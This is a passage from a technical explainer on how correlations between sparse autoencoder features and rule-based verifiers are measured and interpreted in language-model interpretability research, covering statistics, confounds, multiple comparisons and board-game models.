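# Correlations between sparse autoencoder features and rule-based verifiers as evidence of what a language model has learned

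## Sparse autoencoder features, rule-based verifiers and three claims about learning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a combination of many separate features. Each feature is a single unit that is off for most text and on for some. To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher can write a short program that checks a rule about the text, run it over many examples, and see whether the feature is on when the rule holds. The feature and the rule sometimes agree closely, but it is harder to say what this agreement shows about the language model, especially about what it learned in training.

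In an early study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on a single-layer language model and found a feature that activates on long runs of the capital letters A, T, C and G, the usual notation for DNA. To check whether the feature tracks DNA, they used a program that models DNA as random strings of those four letters. It estimates whether a stretch of text is likelier under that model than under the training data as a whole, and outputs yes or no. The feature's activation and the program's output had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The program's errors explain part of the shortfall. In the disagreements the team examined, the feature was nearly always active on real DNA that the program's strict rule missed, such as a sequence with a space in it.

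It seems fair to call this feature a DNA detector, but several explanations of the model's behaviour fit the same number. The model may have learned to recognise DNA and may rely on this feature to predict the letters that follow. Or text made of four capital letters may be so unlike other text that even an untrained network would respond to it distinctively, and the SAE may have picked up that difference. Or the model may register DNA at this point in its processing but not use that information later.

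### What a feature is

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, the model maintains a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Since the layers communicate only through the residual stream, it is an obvious place to look for what the model has computed. However, its individual entries need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space, and the weights that read from or write to it to match, would leave the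 model's behaviour unchanged.

Neurons, the units inside a layer, are also hard to interpret. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies a possible cause called superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works tolerably well as long as few features occur at once. If superposition is the cause, the meaningful units are directions in the space of activations, which researchers have to find.

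An SAE searches for them without labels. Take an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, from the residual stream or from inside a layer, and an SAE with $n$ features, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and the decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

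Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, a number that is zero when the feature is off. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$ below, is the feature's decoder direction: what the feature adds to the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ for each unit of activation. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

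The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Without a penalty like this, an SAE with more features than $x$ has entries could reconstruct $x$ perfectly by using many features at once, and no single feature would be worth interpreting.

The main variants differ in how they keep most features at zero. A ReLU SAE, the version above, sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty to push more features to zero, but the penalty also shrinks the remaining activations. A TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues favour, keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes everything below it, and penalises the number of active features instead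 of the size of their activations.

None of these losses refers to a rule-checking program, so the SAE was not trained to produce features that match one. That is a reason to take a match seriously. But the losses don't refer to the language model's output either, so an SAE can devote a feature to any pattern that helps it rebuild the activations, whether or not the rest of the model uses that pattern.

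SAEs also reconstruct activations only approximately. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The rest is error that no feature covers. A concept also does not always correspond to a single feature. Bricken and colleagues' main feature for Arabic script was inactive on the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature was active instead. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) accordingly warn against taking an inactive feature to mean that the information is missing.

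### How features get their names

Training gives each feature a number but no description. People named the first features by reading the text that activated them, but there are now millions, so researchers use another language model for most of this work. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a widely applicable pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They record each feature's activations over 10 million tokens of text, show a language model 40 short excerpts that activated the feature, and ask for a brief description. They then score the description by how often a second model can use it to tell text that activates the feature from text that does not.

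A label of this kind mostly describes a loose correlation between the feature and the input. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had annotated and found only 235 distinct labels. "Plural nouns" alone named 101 features, spread over 18 layers of two models. Those features cannot all have the same function, and a high score for the label would not distinguish them. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines a further concern, whether labels still hold when the wording or script changes.

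### Property verifiers and outcome verifiers

A verifier is a deterministic program that applies a fixed rule and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail. Its advantage over a label is that anyone can read the rule and run it again with the same result. However, rules are hard to write for some features. Bricken and colleagues could write one for DNA, but thought it would be difficult to write one for text about fantasy games. For more abstract features, Templeton and colleagues asked a language model to rate how well each excerpt fitted the proposed meaning. Such a rating may be useful, but it is a judgement rather than the verdict of a fixed rule.

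Some verifiers, called property verifiers, compute a fact about the input. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied a chess model trained only on lists of moves. They define a board state property as a function $g$ from boards to $\{0,1\}$. For example, one function returns 1 when a knight is on f3. There is one such function for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, 768 in all, and a program can evaluate any of them by replaying the moves. The DNA program is also a property verifier.

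An outcome verifier scores what the model produced. It might run the model's program against a set of tests, or compare the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution. For the second kind, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines a function $R(y)$ that equals 1 if the final answer extracted from the model's complete response $y$ is correct, and 0 otherwise.

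Developers use outcome verifiers for training as well as measurement. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples several complete answers, or rollouts, to each problem, and the verdict on each rollout is its reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *IRDS* that the verifier replaces the reward model that earlier methods trained on human preferences, and that RLVR has become the default way to improve a model's mathematics. A common form of RLVR compares rollouts to the same problem. If the model solves a problem with probability $P$, the variance of the reward contains the factor $P(1-P)$, which is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. Because the verdict never varies on such problems, the model learns nothing from them, and neither does a researcher who compares passing and failing rollouts within one problem.

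A correlation with an outcome verdict is the harder kind to interpret, because the verdict depends on everything that made the answer right or wrong. A feature that is more active in rollouts that pass than in rollouts that fail may track sound reasoning. It may also track the topic, if the model is better at algebra than at geometry, or a neatly formatted final line that the verifier can extract. Length is another candidate, because the high-reward answers in the data behind *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) were longer than the low-reward ones. Topic, formatting and length would each be a confound, a third property that drives both the feature and the verdict. The verifier in $R(y)$ also checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning passes too.

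Property verdicts have confounds as well. Knights stand on f3 in many openings, so a feature for the early part of a game would correlate with the knight rule. The researcher can control for this by picking positions from the same stage of the game that differ in where the knight is. Nobody can set the outcome of a rollout while holding the rest of the answer fixed, because the verdict is about the answer itself. The timing also differs, since the moves already played determine whether the knight is on f3, while the verdict on a half-finished solution still depends on text the model has yet to write. A feature that correlates with that verdict may be a forecast of success, part of its cause, or neither.

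### Three claims and their tests

People who report a feature-verifier correlation may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that one can read the verdict, or something close to it, off the model's activations. A correlation that holds up on fresh examples supports this directly. The standard tool for reading off a verdict is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a label. For a yes-or-no verdict, it computes a weighted sum $w^\top x + b$ and answers yes when the sum is positive. Because the probe is trained on the verdicts, unlike the SAE, it is the natural benchmark for how much a single feature captures. "Present" has to mean something like "easy to read off", because the raw list of moves already determines where the knight is, though finding it requires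 replaying the game. The claim therefore needs checks for confounds and a comparison with an equally simple readout from the input itself.

A stronger claim is that training put the information there. Bricken and colleagues raised this worry about their own features, because activations reflect both the data and what the model does to it, and regularities in text can persist in the activations of a network that has learned nothing. To test for this, they repeated the measurement on a network without the learning. They shuffled the entries within each of the trained model's weight matrices, which preserves the overall distribution of weights but destroys their arrangement, and then trained a new SAE on the shuffled model's activations. A model trained with RLVR has usually already been trained on a vast amount of text, so a feature that correlates with passing may predate the reinforcement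 learning. Attributing the feature to the reward therefore requires a narrower comparison, between measurements taken before and after the reinforcement learning.

The third claim, that the model uses the information, concerns what happens downstream of the feature. No amount of watching settles it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, put the mismatch in a few words: "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional." To test for use, a researcher changes the feature while the model runs and watches the output. Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero, or to its average. Steering adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream. In symbols, if the feature's activation is $z_i$ and the researcher wants it to be $z_i'$, the edit is

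$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i ,$$

with $z_i' = 0$ for the plain form of ablation, while steering replaces the bracket with a number of the researcher's choosing. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this form because it leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If the researcher instead swapped $x$ for an edited $\hat{x}$, the output would also change on account of everything the SAE had failed to rebuild.

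Researchers had found that a language model can represent a property without using it before SAEs were applied to language models. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the directions a probe relies on from the model's activations and measures how the model's behavior changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that the probe's performance did not indicate how much the property mattered to the task. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes the method's control, which removes the same number of random directions to check whether that does less damage. This control can also be used with SAE features. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe could read three quantities from small bracket-sequence models, which used only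 one of them.

Intervention results can also be misread. If the model carries the same information along two routes, ablating one feature may change nothing even though the model normally uses it. Conversely, Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an edit that changed the model's answer by sending a signal down a path that is normally dormant, and so gave the wrong account of how the unedited model reaches its answer.

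## How the correlation between a feature and a verifier is measured

To find a feature that correlates with a verifier, a researcher collects examples, runs the verifier on each one, and records the SAE's activations while the model processes the same text. The researcher then pools each feature's activations on an example into a single number and computes a statistic relating each feature in the dictionary to the verifier's results. Finally, the researcher keeps the features with the best scores and tests them again on new examples. Depending on the choices made at each step, the correlations reported in two papers may measure different things.

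### Examples and verdicts

The choice of examples sets the base rate $p$, the share of examples with a positive verdict, which affects several of the statistics below. It can also make a feature seem to match a rule better than it does. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines a shortcut called top-and-random sampling, in which half the examples are those that activate the feature most strongly and half are random. Suppose a feature responds only to dogs and the rule is "mentions an animal". Every top example satisfies the rule, and a small random sample may contain few examples that mention other animals, on which the feature is off. The rule then looks like a good match although it is far too broad.

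Leaving out unclear cases has a similar effect. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a given basketball player, film, city or song. They prompted the model for these facts, labelled the entity "known" if at least two answers were right and "unknown" if all were wrong, and discarded the rest. A feature will probably separate these two groups better than it would separate a sample that included the unclear cases.

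Errors in a verifier's verdicts usually weaken the measured correlation. Ferrando and colleagues checked answers by approximate string matching, and they acknowledge that a lucky guess could lead them to mislabel an entity. If a verifier gets 5 per cent of its verdicts wrong at random, and half the examples are positive, every correlation shrinks by a tenth. Errors that follow a pattern, such as rejecting correct answers in an unusual format, are worse because they can create a false correlation.

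### Positions

A feature has an activation at every token, so the researcher has to choose which token to read it at. To test for knowledge of an entity, Ferrando and colleagues read the activation at the last token of the name, the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. To predict whether an answer would be right, they used a token at the end of the prompt. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, also used the end of the prompt, where the model has processed the programming problem but has not generated any code.

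When a feature's activation is measured at a token in the prompt, it depends only on the prompt. If the model samples ten answers to the same problem, the feature has the same activation for all ten, even if five pass the verifier and five fail. The feature may separate problems the model tends to solve from problems it tends to get wrong, but it cannot separate passing from failing answers to the same problem.

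In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) read features at the tokens the model generates. Activations at these tokens can differ between rollouts, so rollouts of the same problem can be compared. They also reflect what the model has already written, including its formatting and any expression of doubt.

For multiple-choice questions, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) compares six positions: the final prompt token, the question, the block of options, any reasoning the model generates, the text of the correct option, and the text of the wrong option the model favours most. A researcher needs the answer key to locate the last two, so a correlation there may help to diagnose an error but cannot be used to predict one.

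### Pooling

When the verdict covers many tokens, the researcher has to pool. For a single feature, write $z_{j,t}$ for its activation at token $t$ of example $j$, and $T_j$ for the set of tokens to include. The two usual choices are

$$a_j^{\max} = \max_{t \in T_j} z_{j,t}, \qquad a_j^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t \in T_j} z_{j,t}.$$

A feature's maximum activation over an answer captures even brief activity, but it tends to grow with the answer's length. A feature that is active at random on one token in 200 will be active at least once in 39 per cent of 100-token answers and 92 per cent of 500-token answers. If wrong answers are longer, this feature will correlate with failure even though it responds to nothing in particular.

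The mean has the opposite problem, because it shrinks a brief but informative signal as answers get longer. A single activation of 10 gives a mean of 0.1 in a 100-token answer and 0.02 in a 500-token one. Cho and colleagues found that, on tasks with long outputs, features they selected by maximum pooling worked as steering directions but those selected by mean pooling failed. The two methods give the same result when the answer is one token long.

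Maximum pooling is also sensitive to a single stray token. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a feature for Portuguese on eight Portuguese texts and twelve controls. One control, a vocabulary list, contained a Portuguese loanword on which the feature reached 5.56, compared with 2.96 on a real Portuguese sentence. Without that control, maximum pooling would have separated the Portuguese texts from the controls perfectly. Averaging the three highest activations in each text restored the perfect separation, and the benchmark uses that form of pooling throughout.

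### Correlation, the t-statistic and the separation score

After pooling, each example $j$ has an activation $a_j$ and a verdict $y_j$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line. With a binary verdict it simplifies to a difference between two means:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)(y_j - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_j (y_j - \bar y)^2}} = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_0}{s_a}\sqrt{p(1-p)} .$$

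Here $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the feature's mean activations on passing and failing examples, and $s_a$ is the standard deviation of its activations across all examples. The value is 0 when the two means are equal, and otherwise its sign shows which is higher. The formula needs only running totals, so Cho and colleagues can compute it for hundreds of thousands of features without storing the activations.

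A feature can be reliable when it is on and still have a low correlation with the verifier. Suppose half of all examples pass, and a feature is on for 1 per cent of all examples, every one of which passes. Its correlation with passing is only 0.10, because it is off for nearly all the examples that pass.

The t-statistic divides the same difference in means by its estimated sampling error:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}},$$

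where $s_1$, $s_0$ and $n_1$, $n_0$ are the standard deviations and sizes of the two groups. It measures how strong the evidence for a difference is, and says little about how large the difference is. For a given correlation, $t$ grows roughly with the square root of the number of examples. A correlation of 0.1 over 1,000 examples and one of 0.01 over 100,000 both give a $t$ of about 3.2, so values from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

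Papers also differ in which activations they include. Tahimic and Cheng take means and standard deviations over non-zero activations only. Their $t$ therefore compares how strong the feature is when it is on, and leaves out how often it is on. A feature that is on for 70 per cent of failing programs and 10 per cent of passing ones, at the same typical strength, would have a $t$ near zero.

The separation score, which Ferrando and colleagues use for known and unknown entities, leaves out strength instead. It is the difference between two firing rates:

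$$s = f_1 - f_0, \qquad f_1 = \frac{\#\{j : a_j > 0,\ y_j = 1\}}{n_1}, \qquad f_0 = \frac{\#\{j : a_j > 0,\ y_j = 0\}}{n_0}.$$

The feature in the last example has a separation score of 0.6 for failure, which is calculated by swapping the two groups. The score ranges from −1 to 1. A barely active feature counts as much as a strongly active one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses only the order of the activations. It is the probability that a random positive example has a higher activation than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

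$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(a_+ > a_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_+ = a_-).$$

A feature unrelated to the verdict has an AUROC of 0.5. Ties matter because most features are off on most text. If the researcher records only whether the feature is on, AUROC equals $(1+s)/2$, where $s$ is the separation score, so a separation score of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.6. Neither measure depends on the base rate.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 such statistics fell when they damaged a rule that matched its feature. In the first test they removed half of the rule's positive verdicts at random, and in the second they added as many false positive verdicts as there were true ones. Correlation and F1 (defined below) passed both tests. AUROC, in the form above, failed the first when positive verdicts were rare. For example, if a rule holds on 1 per cent of examples and the feature is on for exactly those,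 removing half the positive verdicts lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.71. AUROC only falls from 1 to 0.997, because it averages over all the negatives and the feature is off on nearly all of them. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a feature matches a rule that seldom holds, such as "a knight is on f3".

### Precision, recall and the base rate

To treat a feature as a detector, the researcher sets a threshold and predicts a positive verdict whenever the activation exceeds it. Write $TP$ for the number of correct positive predictions, $FP$ for the false alarms and $FN$ for the positives the feature missed. Then

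$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that occur where the verifier is positive, and recall is the share of the verifier's positives where the feature activates. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names precision and recall because they treat the rule as a prediction of the feature.

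F1 has an awkward property when positives are common. A feature that is on for every example has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

A feature that is active on every example has an F1 score of 0.46 when 30 per cent of examples are positive, 0.67 at 50 per cent and 0.82 at 70 per cent, even though its activity gives no information about the verdict. The score also depends on which verdict counts as positive. If 70 per cent of programs fail, the same feature scores 0.82 as a detector of failure and 0.46 as a detector of success.

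Tuning the threshold makes this worse. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that an uninformative detector that fires on a share $c$ of examples has an expected F1 of $2cp/(p+c)$, where $p$ is the share of examples that are positive. This rises with $c$, so the best threshold for such a detector is one that labels every example positive. The coverage metric that Karvonen and colleagues use for game-playing models also takes the best F1 over thresholds, but the problem is smaller for properties that rarely hold.

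F1 can be misleading for code, where a small model may fail most of its tasks. Tahimic and Cheng's best feature for predicting incorrect programs had a recall of 0.985, a precision of 0.703 and an F1 of 0.821. A feature that was always on would have an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of programs that fail, so it would do as well if $p$ were about 0.7. The best feature's AUROC, around 0.6, suggests a much weaker relationship than its F1 does. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the always-on score for comparison.

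### A confound in numbers

None of these statistics can detect a confound. Suppose a dataset has 500 algebra problems and 500 geometry problems. The model solves 90 per cent of the algebra and 30 per cent of the geometry. A feature is on for 10 per cent of the algebra problems and 80 per cent of the geometry problems, perhaps because it responds to words for shapes. Within each topic, whether the feature is on has nothing to do with whether the model succeeds. The expected counts are:

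| | Algebra | Geometry | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature on, pass | 45 | 120 | 165 |
| Feature on, fail | 5 | 280 | 285 |
| Feature off, pass | 405 | 30 | 435 |
| Feature off, fail | 45 | 70 | 115 |

In algebra, the model passes 45 of 50 problems with the feature on and 405 of 450 with it off, which is 90 per cent both times. In geometry, both rates are 30 per cent. But in the combined data, the model passes 37 per cent of problems with the feature on and 79 per cent with it off. For two yes-or-no variables, the Pearson correlation is

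$$r = \frac{165 \times 115 - 285 \times 435}{\sqrt{600 \times 400 \times 450 \times 550}} \approx -0.43 .$$

A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude, with good statistical support ($t$ is about −15), that the feature predicts errors. More data would not help, because the correlation would settle at −0.43 and $t$ would keep growing in magnitude.

The correlation of −0.43 between the feature and passing comes entirely from the topic. The feature has a correlation of 0.70 with geometry, passing has one of −0.61, and the product of the two is −0.43. This product rule holds whenever there are two topics and the feature and passing are unrelated within each. A confound therefore has to correlate fairly strongly with both the feature and the verifier to produce a large correlation between them, though topic, length and format often do.

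The remedy is stratification: split the examples by the suspected confound, compute the statistic within each group, and combine the results. For a difference in means, this gives

$$\Delta = \sum_k w_k\,(\bar a_{k,1} - \bar a_{k,0}),$$

where $k$ runs over the topics and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Both differences are zero in the example, so $\Delta$ is zero too. With several rollouts per problem, each problem can be its own group, which removes everything the rollouts have in common, including topic and difficulty.

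Ferrando and colleagues use a stricter version, in which they compute a separation score for each of four entity types and rank features by the lowest score. A feature that separated known from unknown films but not known from unknown cities would score near zero, even if it did well overall. This method suits a search for general features, although it can discard a feature that is real but specific to films.

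Stratification controls only for confounds the researcher has thought of and recorded, and the groups soon become small. Nourbakhsh and colleagues score every feature on how far its activation depends on the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the options, and properties of the text such as topic and length. Each score is a percentile among the features they tested, and they drop any feature whose highest score is above 0.80. Because percentiles are relative, this removes the tested features that depend most on these properties but doesn't show that the remaining features are independent of them.

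Controlling for some variables is also risky. If a feature for double-checking leads the model to write longer and better answers, comparing only answers of equal length would hide part of the feature's relationship with success.

Sometimes nearly all examples of one kind contain the confound, so there is little to compare within a group. For example, researchers have looked for reasoning features by contrasting step-by-step solutions with direct answers, but step-by-step solutions also contain many words like "Wait" and "But". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests for this confound directly by inserting a few of these words into text that contains no reasoning. The insertions activated many of the supposed reasoning features across 22 combinations of model and settings.

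### The best of many features

When a researcher computes a statistic for every feature in an SAE, some features will score high by chance. At the conventional 5 per cent significance level, about 5,000 out of 100,000 unrelated features would appear to correlate with the verifier's verdict.

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, work out how large the best of these chance correlations is likely to be. With $n$ examples, the correlation between a verdict and an unrelated feature behaves roughly like a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. The largest among $m$ independent features is then about

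$$\max_i |r_i| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}} .$$

For 100,000 unrelated features and 1,000 examples, the formula gives a maximum chance correlation of 0.15. This is a slight overestimate, since the typical maximum is closer to 0.14, but one search in twenty would exceed 0.16. The same theory gives a chance correlation of about 0.4 for the best weighted sum of ten of these features.

The largest correlation expected by chance depends much more on the number of examples than on the number of features. Cho and colleagues search over 400,000 features in one model. They have 4,000 examples for this search on most of their benchmarks, where the largest chance correlation should be below 0.08, but only 108 on one safety benchmark, where it should be about 0.45.

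The normal approximation can fail badly when both the feature and the positive verdict are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are positive and each of 100,000 features is on for two examples at random. About nine of those features will be on only for positives, and each will have a correlation of 0.45 with the verdict. Many SAE features are this sparse, so estimating the chance level from the data is safer.

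Label permutation tests whether the strongest correlation among all the features could be due to chance. The researcher keeps the activations fixed, shuffles the verdicts among the examples, recomputes the statistic for every feature, and records the largest value. Repeating this 999 times, for example, gives 999 maxima from data with no real relationship between features and verdicts. If $b$ of them equal or exceed the maximum from the unshuffled data, the p-value is $(b+1)/1000$. Shuffling the verdicts preserves how sparse the features are and how much they overlap, so the researcher doesn't have to assume anything about their distribution.

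Cho and colleagues ran a simple form of this check on a multiple-choice benchmark. With the real verdicts, the best feature's correlation rose from 0.14 in an early layer to 0.34 in the last. With shuffled verdicts, only one layer had a feature above their selection threshold, and its correlation was 0.038. The gap is wide, although a single shuffle cannot give a precise p-value.

Shuffling the verdicts across the whole dataset tests only whether chance could explain the correlation, and the feature in the geometry example would pass easily. It is more useful to shuffle them within each topic, which also tests whether differences between topics could explain it. Each topic keeps its pass rate, so the shuffled correlations in the geometry example also cluster around −0.43, and the real one no longer stands out.

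### False discoveries and knockoffs

Comparing every feature with the chance maximum guards against even one false positive, so it misses many weaker features. A researcher who wants a list of candidates may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features selected. The standard procedure, published by Benjamini and Hochberg in 1995, sorts the p-values of all $m$ features from smallest to largest, finds the last position $k$ at which the p-value is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the target rate, and selects the first $k$ features. With 100,000 features and a target of 10 per cent, a list of 50 features requires p-values of at most 0.00005. The procedure's basic guarantee that the false discovery rate stays within the target assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way, which is hard to check for SAE features.

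Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a different method that allows for overlap between features. For each feature, it generates a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but that the researcher creates without looking at the labels. Swapping a feature with its knockoff should leave the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. A single regression then predicts the label from the features and knockoffs together, and each feature gets the score

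$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| ,$$

the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, its knockoff is as likely to come out ahead as the feature is, so $W_j$ is positive or negative with equal probability. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. For a threshold $t$, let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features that score $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or lower. The method selects every feature that scores at least $\tau$, the smallest $t$ for which

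$$1 + N_-(t) \le q\,N_+(t) .$$

Enkhbayar applied this method to a 70-million-parameter model, using 4,096 film-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar tested the 512 features with the highest average activation out of the SAE's 32,768. With $q$ at 10 per cent, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

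Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise. The first claim is better supported than the second. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about the label beyond what the other features provide, so the method may select neither of two near-duplicate features, even though both correlate with the label. Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative scores as signs of misleading features, but irrelevant features produce negative scores half the time.

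The 10 per cent limit applies to the average over repeated studies and does not bound the errors in this list. It also requires knowing the joint distribution of the features, which Enkhbayar approximates as normal even though SAE activations are never negative and are mostly zero. The construction needs more examples than features, so 32,256 features were excluded before the test, and some of these may have been rare but informative. A feature that tracks a confound such as topic can pass both this test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because the confound produces a real association with the label.

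### Testing on held-out data

Even when the best feature's correlation with the verifier is real, it is usually overestimated on the data used to select the feature, because chance helped that feature rank first. The researcher therefore sets some examples aside before the search and recomputes the correlation on them, this time testing only the selected feature. With 1,000 held-out examples, an unrelated feature would have a correlation within about 0.06 of zero 95 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.15 on these examples is therefore strong evidence of a real relationship, whereas the same value from the search would be almost no evidence.

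Setting a threshold for the feature requires a third set of examples. Ferrando and colleagues use 50 per cent of their data to select features, 10 per cent to set the threshold and 40 per cent for the final test. Their best feature for predicting whether an answer would be correct reached an AUROC of 0.73 on the test set. Tahimic and Cheng divide their programming problems in the same proportions.

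The held-out split has to keep related examples together. Nourbakhsh and colleagues extracted activations from about 1.47 million prompts, which they made from roughly 22,500 questions by varying the template, option order and response format across two models. They split the data by original question, so no question appears on both sides. If they had split the prompts at random, a feature that responds to the wording of particular questions could have passed the held-out test. Rollouts of the same problem need to be kept together for the same reason. The p-values also need to reflect the number of separate questions, since a hundred versions of one question provide much less evidence than a hundred different questions.

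Held-out examples from the same source share its confounds, so a more demanding test uses text of a different kind. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, AI agents chose features using sentences they wrote themselves, and the evaluators then tested the features on a fixed set of other texts. Three of the features that agents chose for Portuguese did not activate on an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain but did activate on English controls such as a warranty statement.

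## Models trained on board games and grammars, where the rule is known

When a feature and a verifier disagree on ordinary text, the feature, the rule or the choice of examples may be at fault. Board games and artificial grammars remove much of this doubt, because a program can compute the exact state of the game or sentence at every token. Researchers can also train a small model only on this data, so they know everything it could have learned from.

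### Chess and Othello models that never see a board

Karvonen and colleagues worked with two models of the same design, each with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. One was trained on 16 million human chess games, and the other on 20 million Othello games in which both sides made random legal moves. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips any straight line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of the player's colour. The models' only input is a list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" for chess. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time, which would be hard without some record of where the pieces are.

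The team trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer, with 4,096 or 8,192 features each. Their verifiers were the piece-on-square properties described earlier and strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned to its king. These models represent a piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as white or black. The team therefore recorded only the activations immediately before White's moves, so that the moving player's knight, for example, was always white.

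They also left out pieces on their starting squares. Most pieces are still there early in a game, so a feature that tracks only position in the text can predict much of the board. To measure this effect, they scored an SAE trained after the first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board. Its board reconstruction score was 0.01 without these pieces and 0.52 with them, which shows that a confound can produce most of a score even when the verifier is perfect.

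### Coverage and board reconstruction

Coverage measures how well the best single feature matches each property. It first turns every feature into a yes-or-no detector. If $z_i^{\max}$ is the highest activation of feature $i$ in the data, and $t$ is a threshold from 0 to 0.9, the detector is

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_i(x) > t\,z_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

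For each property $g$ in a set $\mathcal{G}$, coverage takes the highest F1 that any feature reaches, and then averages over the properties:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

Board reconstruction lets many features contribute to the same property. On 1,000 games, the team found every feature that detects a property with a precision of at least 0.95. They then predicted that the property holds whenever any of these features is on:

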